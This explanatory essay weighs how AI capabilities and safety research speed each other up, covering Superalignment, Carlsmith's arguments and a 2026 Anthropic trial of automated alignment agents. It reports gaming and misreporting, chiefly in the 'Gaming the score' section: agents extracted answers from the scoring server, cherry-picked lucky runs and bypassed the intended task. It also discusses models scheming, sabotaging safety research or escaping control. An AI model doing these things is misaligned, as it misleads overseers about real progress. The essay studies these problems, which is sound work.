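# Feedback between AI capabilities and AI safety research

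## The two effects and a way to compare them

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that hold conversations, write software and, increasingly, carry out research with little human help. A system's capabilities are the tasks it can perform and how well it performs them. Its alignment is its tendency to use those capabilities as people intend. Both definitions follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues. A system can be highly capable but poorly aligned, or the reverse. For example, a coding program that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault is good at getting tests to pass but poorly aligned with the programmer, who wanted working code.

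Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, while safety research aims to reduce the harm they cause. Alignment research is a large part of safety research, which also includes work on testing, monitoring and preventing misuse. Governments have taken up the idea that safety research should keep pace with capabilities. Singapore convened a scientific meeting in May 2026 with this as its stated purpose, according to Singapore AISI's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Keeping pace is an awkward goal, though, because progress in either field can speed up the other.

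Progress in capabilities can speed up safety research, since AI systems can do some of the work. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists jobs that AI systems already do, such as labeling the neurons inside other models and reading a model's written reasoning for signs that it is gaming its training.

Safety research, in turn, can speed up AI. Bengio and colleagues recount that in the year before the 2026 International AI Safety Report, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they added safeguards and released the models. This safety work put more capable AI on the market sooner if the developers would otherwise have held the models back, but it only made the release safer if they would have released them anyway. Much of the dispute about this second effect depends on similar questions about what would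 have happened without the safety work.

### The capability frontier and the safety range

In an earlier 2025 essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith offers a deliberately crude model of safety keeping up with capabilities, in which the power of AI systems is measured on a single scale. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. Capabilities research raises the frontier, and safety research extends the range. Safety fails when the frontier moves beyond the range, because the developer then has a system it does not know how to control.

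Carlsmith's analogy is an expedition into a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. The explorers carry a heat lamp that melts slime (safety research) and a weak flashlight that helps them see it (evaluation of risks). They also need the self-control to stand still until they have cleared the way (what Carlsmith calls capability restraint).

A feedback loop can drive each line. In the capability feedback loop, better AI systems do more of the research that produces still better systems, so the frontier climbs faster the higher it gets. In the safety feedback loop, developers use systems that are safe to use to extend the safety range, which gives them safe access to stronger systems that can extend it further. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capability loop or to restrain it by making people better at judging risks and holding back. In the model, however, restraint also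 removes the feedback from the safety loop, because safety researchers get no better AI to work with while developers hold the frontier still.

The model leaves out a lot, as Carlsmith says. Capability has many dimensions, safety comes in degrees, and every developer has its own frontier and range, so one careful company does not protect the world from a careless one. The most pointed criticism came from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, in the comments under *AI for AI safety*. Wentworth denied that the two lines are mostly independent or that most interventions move only one of them, either of which would be a good reason to treat them separately. Carlsmith agreed that the lines are not independent but kept the distinction, because risk grows with the frontier and the ability to make AI safe has to keep up with it.

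Wentworth's objection is fair, but it clarifies the problem more than it resolves it. If most actions move both lines, a good safety result is not enough to show that an action helped. We also need to know how far the action moved each line.

Nobody has measured where the lines are. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives an informed guess that, as of March, capabilities were still growing exponentially. It also guesses that newer models were better aligned than older ones, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

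### How safety work moves the frontier

Safety research advances capabilities most directly through its techniques, since a method that gets a system to do what its users mean also makes it a better product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, is both an alignment technique and a way to make a chatbot that people will pay for. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues more generally that alignment difficulties may hold back capabilities, because developers cannot make good use of uncontrollable systems in research or products. If so, solving an alignment problem may allow capabilities to advance faster.

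Safety concerns also draw people into the field, and some of them start companies. Dario Amodei, who now runs the frontier company Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he was working on the risks of AI by 2016. A company like Anthropic has a safety reason to push capabilities. *The Checklist*, an essay on what Anthropic would have to do to succeed at AI safety, says that the ability to do safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology.

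Warnings about AI risk can also attract attention and money to AI. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's public statements about risk have brought accusations of hype. The accusation has some logic whatever the speaker's motives, because a warning that AI may soon be powerful enough to endanger people is also a forecast of powerful AI, which investors can act on even if they ignore the danger.

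Finally, safeguards allow wider deployment, as with the models that might have helped novices make weapons. The revenue from deployment pays for the next model.

A spillover is any gain in capabilities, or in investment in them, that comes through one of these routes. Using AI for safety research can also produce spillovers. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* urges safety researchers to build tools that automate their work. It concedes a significant risk that the tools will speed up capabilities research too, but its author expects safety to gain more.

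### Rate times time

Some simple arithmetic puts all of this on one scale. It is an illustration and makes no forecast. Suppose that safety researchers do r units of useful work a year, and that T years remain until AI reaches some capability level for which the work has to be ready. The work done by then is

W = r × T.

Now suppose that some action raises the rate by a fraction a, and also shortens the time by a fraction b. The work becomes

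r(1 + a) × T(1 − b) = W × (1 + a)(1 − b).

The action increases the total only if (1 + a)(1 − b) is greater than 1, which rearranges to a > b/(1 − b).

Suppose a field does 100 units of safety research a year and has five years until AI reaches the capability level, for a total of 500 units. A new safety-minded company raises the rate by 30 per cent through its hiring and published research, but the competition it adds shortens the time by 20 per cent, to four years. The total is then 130 × 4 = 520, a small gain. To break even, the company would have to raise the rate by 0.2/0.8, or 25 per cent. If it had raised the rate by only 20 per cent, the total would have been 120 × 4 = 480, a loss, even though the two percentages match.

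The difference between b and b/(1 − b) hardly matters for small changes but matters a lot for large ones. An action that halves the time must double the rate to break even, and one that cuts the time by three quarters must quadruple it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses the halving case to argue against a race between countries to build human-level AI. If development runs twice as fast, researchers can use the AI systems at any given level for only half as long before stronger ones replace them. Competition also pulls people and computing power away from safety, so in a race the rate is more likely to fall than to double.

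The same arithmetic covers AI systems that do research. Say that AI multiplies the rate of safety research by m_s and the rate of capabilities research by m_c. The capability level now arrives after T/m_c years, and the work done by then is

r × m_s × T/m_c = W × m_s/m_c.

The ratio m_s/m_c is the relative speed-up. In the earlier example, safety researchers do 100 units of work a year for five years, or 500 units in total, before the capability level is reached. If AI makes safety research three times as fast and capabilities research five times as fast, the level is reached after one year, and safety researchers have done 300 units, 40 per cent less than before. If the multipliers are four for safety and two for capabilities, the level is reached after 2.5 years and the total is 400 × 2.5 = 1,000 units. If the multipliers are equal, the total stays at 500 units and only the date changes.

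Real multipliers would change from year to year, so it matters which field speeds up first. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares two scenarios. In one, AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast in 2030 but doesn't do the same for alignment research until 2032. Those two years would produce twenty years' worth of capabilities progress at today's pace, but only about two years' worth of alignment research. In the other, safety research speeds up first, and researchers solve key problems before anyone urgently needs the solutions.

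The same essay rates ten research areas from 1 to 10 on how readily AI could speed them up. The safety areas average 5.21 and the capabilities areas 6.45, largely because success in capabilities research is easier to check. The scores average one person's judgements, made after about a week's thought, with those of chatbots, and they can't be used as speed-ups in the formula. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide misbehaviour. m_s also varies with the type of safety work. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* reports that AI agents had become far more useful than they were six months earlier, but suggests that the gain depends mostly on how empirical or conceptual the work is.

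### Two assumptions

The arithmetic assumes that a given capability level requires a fixed amount of safety work. Nobody knows that amount, and whether a change in W matters depends on it. A fall from 500 to 300 units does no harm if 200 are enough, and a rise to 1,000 is still too little if 10,000 are needed. Anthropic's Alignment Science team thinks that a definitive solution to alignment could easily take many years, longer than competition in the industry is likely to allow. The amount may also depend on which designs developers pursue, since some may be easier to make safe than others.

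The formula also assumes that labour can replace calendar time, so that a thousand AI agents working for a week can do the work of a few dozen people over a year. This is plausible for writing code or checking proofs, but much less so for passing laws or reaching agreements between rival states, which *Against racing to AGI* counts among the things AI cannot speed up at will. Where safety depends on institutions, AI's early arrival does more harm than the formula shows, and speeding up safety and capabilities research by the same factor is a net loss for safety.

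A related difficulty is that units of work differ in value. The economist Li Gan points out that research on today's models may not carry over fully to stronger ones, and that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a full model around that unknown. If late work is worth more than early work, losing the last year of research before AI reaches the dangerous level is worse than losing the first.

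### What would have happened anyway

The fractions a and b both describe counterfactual effects, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action. Suppose a safety team publishes a technique that every company then adopts. If a rival would have found it six months later, the publication brought it six months earlier, however important the technique is.

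Researchers can sometimes observe a counterfactual directly. In an uplift study, some people attempt a task with an AI system and others attempt it without, and the difference in their results is the system's contribution. The history of the AI industry has no comparison group, so researchers cannot directly observe what would have happened if nobody had founded Anthropic.

Anthropic's case for its own existence depends on the size of b. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, the company calls its strategy a bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. That assumes b is zero, in which case any positive a is a gain. If the company instead raised the rate of safety work by 10 per cent and also brought powerful AI closer, there would be a net gain only if b were less than a/(1 + a), or about 9 per cent. If powerful AI would otherwise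 arrive in five years, the gain would disappear once the company brought it forward by about five and a half months. No one can estimate that precisely when powerful AI would arrive without one of its main developers.

Timing is weak evidence of cause. If investment rises after a wave of public warnings, the warnings may have caused the increase, or a jump in capabilities may have prompted both. The people who know most about what a company would otherwise have done usually work there and have a stake in the answer.

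The multipliers m_s and m_c should be easier to estimate, since companies can compare research with and without AI help as it happens. Chan and colleagues recommend doing this separately for safety and capabilities research, using staff surveys and, at greater cost, randomised trials. As of March 2026, they found little data on whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do.

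## The plan to have AI systems do alignment research

### Leike's proposal

Jan Leike, a researcher on OpenAI's alignment team, suggested in March 2022 that people might not have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. In a post on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, Leike borrowed the idea of a minimal viable product, the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. For alignment, this would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning stronger systems.

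Leike thought that people might not be able to find a complete solution to alignment unaided, but that they could probably build a useful AI research assistant. The assistant would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. People would still have to pick out the good ideas, which Leike expected to be easier than coming up with them. Alignment research also had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and automation would let organisations turn computing power directly into research.

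The post also acknowledged that the plan might speed up capabilities. Day-to-day alignment experiments are much like other machine learning research, so a system that can do one can probably do the other, and it might accelerate AI in general more than alignment. Leike replied that machine learning research would probably be automated anyway once models were good enough, in which case the alignment work would not change the overall pace of AI. This argument is plausible for a small team using models trained by others, but it is weaker for a frontier company that makes an automated researcher its own goal, because the company's efforts then help determine when such a system arrives.

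### Superalignment

OpenAI turned the proposal into a company project in July 2023. It set up a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and OpenAI cofounder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to align superintelligence, or AI systems much smarter than people. AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview with Leike, gives the team's deadline as four years. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher at roughly human level, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align stronger systems step by step.

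The first automated researcher would have to be aligned. The team would start by developing a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge, partly by having AI systems help with the judging. It would then run automated searches for bad behaviour in the trained model and for problems in the model's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect them.

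OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured, over four years. Because that amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of the company's total with every later purchase of chips. The schedule was vague. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cites a source who said nobody told the team how to interpret the promise. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

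About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 per cent. They said that the team got far less in the company's quarterly budgets, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. These sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly after resigning in May 2024 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever had left two days before Leike. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company described this as integrating the work more deeply into its research teams.

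Superalignment was therefore a poor test of Leike's idea. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said a lack of computing power held back its more ambitious plans. The episode is better evidence about incentives. Automated researchers can do only as much work as their computing power allows, so once AI systems do most of the research, the relative speed-up of safety and capabilities will depend heavily on how a company divides computing power between them. OpenAI made a public promise about that division and, by these accounts, did not keep it.

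### What OpenAI and Anthropic now aim for

OpenAI still wants an automated researcher, but alignment is now only one of the jobs it would do. The Decoder reported that in autumn 2025 the company set goals of building an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached the first goal, with a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported strong progress toward the 2028 goal.

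OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". That is probably true, but the target of building one does not determine how much of its time will go to alignment. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. It says that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace.

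Anthropic wants to automate alignment research partly so that it can keep pace with AI development. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asks whether models that already help build their successors can also help alignment researchers. In August, Anthropic added that it might want its model Claude to align stronger successors directly, once Claude is better at the research than the best people. There may be little time to prepare. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* considers it plausible that the company's systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including AI research teams, as soon as early 2027.

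Leike, who moved to Anthropic, has kept to the 2022 target. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that researchers have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, rather than align superintelligence directly. They should be able to follow what the model is doing because alignment research is their own field.

Leike considers such a model close, because during 2025 Claude came to write almost all of the alignment team's research code and to run standard experiments mostly by itself. In an informal poll late that year, the team's managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI tools. If output is proportional to staff, their answers imply a speed-up of roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times, which is useful but far from what would be expected of an automated researcher. Leike also reports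 little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is unreliable. Alignment research as a whole is such a task, but Leike hopes that enough of its parts can be made measurable.

### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith's 2025 essays argue for the plan much more fully. The argument starts from the possibility that learning to build superintelligence safely will take a great deal of difficult work. Human researchers are slow and scarce, but this matters less while capabilities research also depends on them. Once large numbers of AI systems do capabilities research, Carlsmith argues, safety research that still depends on humans will probably fall behind. AI capabilities will then exceed the level that developers can handle safely, unless the problem is easy or developers hold back for a long time. Carlsmith worries that something like a sustained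 global pause would be hard to achieve, and concludes that safety research needs AI labour too.

Suppose AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast and leaves the pace of safety research unchanged. By the formula in the previous section, the time until capabilities reach the dangerous level falls from five years to six months, and safety researchers complete 50 units of work instead of 500.

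In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith also argues that Leike's minimal viable product is the right thing to build first. Carlsmith defines it as AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. An aligned superintelligence would meet that definition, so if people could build one by themselves, they could also build the product first and use its help to build the superintelligence. They might be able to build the product even if they could never have built an aligned superintelligence by themselves.

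This is a good argument about what is possible, but it leaves open whether developers could tell that they had succeeded. A company that trusts an unreliable assistant may end up worse off than a company that never built one.

### The sweet spot

Carlsmith uses the term "sweet spot" for a range of capability in which AI systems could radically improve safety but could not overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Better precautions, such as stronger computer security, would extend the range to more capable systems.

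If the world will accept only a limited slowdown in AI development, the slowdown is most useful in the sweet spot. Suppose the limit is a one-year pause. A pause that starts when safety researchers do 100 units of work a year adds 100 units, and one that starts after AI has made their work ten times as fast adds 1,000. Waiting longer might make the year still more productive, but researchers would then be relying on systems that could take over if they chose to.

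Carlsmith is not sure that pausing early would leave less restraint for later. An early pause could make a later one easier, because governments and companies would already have some practice coordinating and some of the infrastructure in place. People also have reason to distrust developers who race toward dangerous capabilities while promising to stop at the last moment. And there may be no usable range of capability in which AI systems are very helpful but not yet dangerous, either because they become dangerous first or because the frontier moves through that range too quickly.

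The calculation also measures restraint in calendar time, which may be the wrong unit. If AI has also made capabilities research ten times as fast, a year's pause in the sweet spot means giving up ten years of progress at the old pace. Developers and governments may resist in proportion to that loss, in which case the same budget would allow a pause of only a tenth of a year. That would add 100 units of safety work, the same as pausing early. The sweet spot keeps its advantage only if resistance to a pause grows more slowly than the value of the AI labour.

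### Whether people have to make the breakthrough first

The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, reject the plan. According to a summary from early 2024 that Carlsmith cites, they think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They would first enhance human minds, for instance by uploading them to computers, and leave alignment to the enhanced humans. This would take a long time, so it would probably require a long halt to AI development. Others think unenhanced humans could make the necessary breakthrough, but agree that AI will be unhelpful or unsafe until they do.

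The argument for this view is that the plan depends on the alignment it is supposed to produce. A system that can solve the hardest parts of alignment may need to plan far ahead and understand people, computer security and its own situation. Such a system could also deceive its users or escape their control, so researchers would have to align it before they could rely on its research. Leahy and colleagues call this an "ordering error" in a 2024 text that Carlsmith quotes.

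Reviewing the research does not solve the problem if the reviewers can't tell good work from bad. A system trying to make alignment fail could sabotage safety research while doing capabilities research properly. More AI labour would then widen the gap between capabilities and safety.

Carlsmith considers these serious concerns, but thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour before really trying to use it. One of Carlsmith's replies is that the assistant only has to match top human experts, and might do so without long-term goals of its own if people give it limited tasks. Carlsmith thinks it quite unlikely that current models are scheming, or feigning cooperation to gain power. If the first AI systems capable of expert alignment research resemble current models, they may not scheme either. If they do scheme, researchers might detect and prevent it. As a frightening last resort, researchers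 could confine the systems and use only work that they can check thoroughly.

Another reply is that much alignment research can be checked like other experimental science, where Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of telling sound work from unsound. Conceptual research, on topics such as threat models and overall strategy, is harder to check because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing. But automated experimenters could help find better ways to evaluate it. For example, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find mistakes they had missed.

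The disagreement comes down to what it takes to build the first trustworthy assistant. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it takes mostly experiments, which people can begin with current systems. If it takes conceptual breakthroughs that no experiment can confirm and that people cannot make alone, they would need help from something other than the assistant they are trying to build. The view of MIRI's leaders would then look much stronger, although their alternative depends on holding AI back long enough to enhance human minds.

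### Whether safety research has a feedback loop

Another objection is that although AI can help with safety research, safety has no feedback loop comparable to the one for capabilities. Safety research speeds up later safety research mainly by making stronger systems safe to use. Capabilities researchers have to build those systems first, and they can use them without waiting for anyone to show that they are safe. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to use the new AI labour for capabilities research. On this view, every advance in AI puts safety research further behind, and only halting AI progress would let it catch up.

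Carlsmith's essays give two partial answers. The first is that capabilities researchers also struggle to evaluate AI work. Models already cheat on the kinds of coding tasks that capabilities research depends on, and anyone who wants to automate biology or business strategy faces similar problems. Companies will therefore pay for solutions, which alignment researchers can also use. Carlsmith concedes that these solutions may come too late if AI research is automated well before other sciences.

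The second answer is that AI can help with safety in ways other than alignment research. It could improve forecasts of risk, strengthen computer security, and help rivals verify that all of them are keeping an agreement. Some of this would slow the capability loop, so alignment research would not have to outpace it.

Neither answer shows that safety will gain as much from AI as capabilities will. If nobody slows down, safety research slows relative to capabilities research whenever the relative speed-up, m_s/m_c, is below 1, which supports the objectors. During a pause, only m_s matters. Carlsmith accepts that restraint would remain extremely important even if researchers automated alignment research.

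### Empirical, conceptual and direct alignment work

How much the plan also speeds up capabilities depends on which kind of alignment work people try to automate. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments, for instance to find which training methods raise a model's score on an alignment benchmark. Conceptual research involves working out what alignment should mean, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct work makes a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising it during training.

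Cotton-Barratt classifies benchmark design as conceptual work, although in practice it is closely tied to running experiments. It is often the hardest part of an empirical project, and AI systems could plausibly take over the rest without taking over that part.

An AI system needs nearly the same abilities for empirical alignment research as for capabilities research. Both mostly involve writing code, running training experiments and interpreting the results. Cotton-Barratt therefore does not see speeding up this kind of automation as a priority. Companies are already on course to build automated capabilities researchers, and the same systems will probably be able to run alignment experiments. In its plan for March 2028, OpenAI expects one system to do both. If that system speeds up both fields equally, a safety researcher who helps to build it sooner does not increase the total safety work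 done in time.

Carlsmith is less worried about spillovers, reasoning that companies already spend so much on capabilities that whatever safety-minded researchers add is probably small and easy to outweigh. That may be right, but if safety researchers can barely change when automated researchers arrive, they can barely bring forward the benefits to alignment either, which weakens the case for trying. They have more influence over how much of the new labour goes to safety once it exists, and Carlsmith notes that efforts to use AI for safety can concentrate on that. Carlsmith favours bringing AI labour forward mainly for applications that are especially useful for safety and overlap little with capabilities research.

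Cotton-Barratt likewise gives more weight to work that would complement a large supply of automated experimenters. These systems will need good measures of alignment to aim at, and people can start specifying those now. Automating conceptual research would also help with this, but it is difficult because there is no clear signal of whether a new idea is progress. Researchers could collect good examples for training, or build benchmarks for conceptual reasoning. Cotton-Barratt warns that automating conceptual research could also contribute to dangerous technologies, but thinks it would probably do more good than harm.

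Direct alignment work could eventually involve the model in its own training. A model that already cared enough about being aligned would reflect on each change to itself, instead of being pushed blindly toward whatever the training rewards. It would then use all of its intelligence to help align itself. But its developers would first have to be confident that it was aligned enough, because a model that wasn't might use that intelligence to move further from what they wanted.

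## Claude agents on weak-to-strong supervision, April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published a small trial of the plan. Nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on an alignment problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had set out in 2023. The agents proposed the ideas, ran the experiments and analysed the results themselves. Progress on this problem is measured by a single number, so the researchers could compare the agents' results with their own.

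### A weak teacher and a strong student

RLHF depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. They will struggle if a model writes a million lines of complicated code, and a model that learns from their ratings may learn their mistakes too. To study this with existing models, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of a superhuman AI, an arrangement known as weak-to-strong supervision.

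In the experiment, researchers first train the small model, the teacher, on the correct answers to some task and have it label new examples, which it does with some errors. They then train the large model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on the correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

A large student model has already learned much from its initial training on text, so the teacher's labels may only have to show it which task people want done. It may then get examples right that the teacher got wrong, whereas a student that copied its teacher exactly would repeat all of the teacher's errors.

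Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far this happens:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is a score on the same test, and the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. Suppose the teacher scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent. A student that scores 70 per cent has recovered 10 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.5. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that scores 58 per cent has a PGR of −0.1. In this example, a PGR of 0.23 corresponds to a score of 64.6 per cent, and a PGR of 0.97 to 79.4 per cent.

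Burns and colleagues used a model at the level of GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4, and typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. An extra training term that reinforced the student's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80 per cent. When the task was to predict which ChatGPT replies people prefer, plain training on the teacher's labels usually recovered only about 10 per cent. Anthropic's agents worked on this harder kind of task.

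Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which the stand-in is probably easier than the real problem. A superhuman model will have learned a lot about how people think, so it may imitate human errors more easily than today's large models imitate the errors of small ones. Today's models were also trained on plenty of human-level work, which makes human-level performance easy to draw out of them, but superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out.

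### Nine agents and a scoring server

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full technical report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a setup in which the teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. Both were small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. The main task was to pick the better of two chat replies. Two other tasks, judging whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct, were kept back for later tests.

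Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and started with the researchers' code for several existing methods. The agents shared findings on a forum and uploaded their code to a common store. The correct answers were outside the sandboxes. An agent could send predictions to a remote server any number of times, and the server returned a PGR each time.

Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work. The computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

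The comparison was uneven. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the researchers' code. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' time. Nobody measured how well the researchers would have done with another five days, or with 800 hours.

Still, other evidence suggests that people find this kind of problem hard. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained an eight-billion-parameter student with a teacher from the same half-billion-parameter Qwen family. The student consistently did better than its teacher, but almost none of the group's changes to the training method reliably helped. The tests used different tasks, so they don't provide a second human baseline, but they make it less likely that the jump from 0.23 to 0.97 was just routine tuning.

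Several of the agents' ideas were simple. One method trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another kept the examples whose labels fitted the way the student internally grouped similar examples, and reached 0.75. A more elaborate method searched the student's internal workings for a signal of which reply was better, gave more weight to examples where that signal agreed with the teacher, and reached 0.93.

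Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. The researchers also spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with the solutions themselves. Leike predicted this in 2022, although here the scoring server did much of the checking. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, an experienced scientist's intuition about which ideas are worth trying.

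### Starting points and workflows

The researchers had given each agent on the team that reached 0.97 a different starting point. These were deliberately vague suggestions, such as using tools for examining a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine got no suggestions and soon settled on a few similar ideas, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. This team made much less progress, although its PGR was still almost three times the human baseline.

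Wen and colleagues tracked the narrowing by having Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculating the entropy of the result. Entropy is zero when all the agents work within one family and rises as they spread out more evenly. It fell quickly in the team without suggestions but not in the team with them.

Chance may explain some of the difference, because the comparison is between only two teams and agents on the same team shared their findings. An August 2026 follow-up on other alignment problems, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), found no correlation between the variety of the agents' ideas and their performance.

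In *Import AI 454*, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark says he thinks that supplying research directions was the only meaningful role people played, and that the main question is when models will be able to do so effectively too (Clark, 2026). This understates the role of people, who also chose the problem, built the datasets and discarded results obtained by cheating. But Clark's question is a good one, and the development runs suggest that Opus 4.6 could not yet supply directions effectively. When the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse. The ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded principled did not work.

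Prescribing a workflow also hurt the agents' performance. Wen and colleagues required agents to propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a quick check, train in full and analyse the results, in that order. These agents rushed into full training even when an idea rested on an untested hypothesis. Without the fixed workflow, agents first ran a small experiment to test the hypothesis and went on only if it held up. The researchers saw this pattern across many development runs but did not test it at full scale.

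### Gaming the score

The agents also engaged in reward hacking, finding ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On the coding task, agents were supposed to get the student to judge whether programs worked, but they ran the programs to find out. They also worked out which programs came from the same AI model and exploited the fact that some models made more mistakes than others.

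Other tricks exploited the scoring server. An agent could repeat a training run with different random settings, keep the luckiest result and build on it. Agents also extracted correct answers from the server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose.

None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to block them. A limit on submissions helped only when it was as tight as around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and cheated in the same ways.

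Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified the hacked entries, and that they do not invalidate the results. That is reasonable for the hacks it detected. But Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions also make the legitimate scores less reliable, because the agents could keep whichever methods happened to do well on the test that produced the 0.97. Part of the test used examples from different sources than the training data, which would normally expose a method that had only learned the quirks of one dataset. On maths and coding, however, methods that exploited such quirks also passed that kind of test. The researchers therefore recommend trying the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

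### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

They applied two of the methods from the chat task to maths and coding. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still double the human baseline. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses from before training, which were much poorer for code than for maths.

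The 0.94 is arguably better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had not developed the method on the maths task. The two results on code show that a method's success can depend heavily on the task. Someone who had tried the second method only on chat and maths would have had good reason to recommend it.

Anthropic then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models, using its production training systems. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* focused on this failure and, like Anthropic's announcement, described the method as the agents' most effective. But the technical report identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well below the best. If the technical report is right, the trial gives no direct evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

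The method relied on how strongly Sonnet 4 preferred one reply to another before any training on the task. The researchers measured this by making the model choose between A and B in a single step, and the preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that letting the model reason first would have worked better. So far there is no example of an agent's discovery being useful in production, though one failed attempt with one method can't show that they are useless there. A production team would also have to consider whether a method runs efficiently and fits its existing systems, which PGR does not measure.

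How much the agents sped up safety research therefore depends on how the work is measured. They were far faster than two people at raising the PGR of a small model, but the trial produced no improvements to a model that people use.

### Problems without a score

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision because it is unusually easy to automate. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing metrics that agents can optimise without gaming. People did that design work in this trial. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) therefore cites the trial as an example of early automation, in which people still make most of the difficult judgements about what the results mean.

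Anthropic hopes that solving the problem it chose could help with the others. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields, researchers could use it to train agents on tasks that are hard to judge, such as deciding which research projects to pursue. People's unreliable judgements would serve as the teacher's labels, and the agents would learn to do better than the people who provided them.

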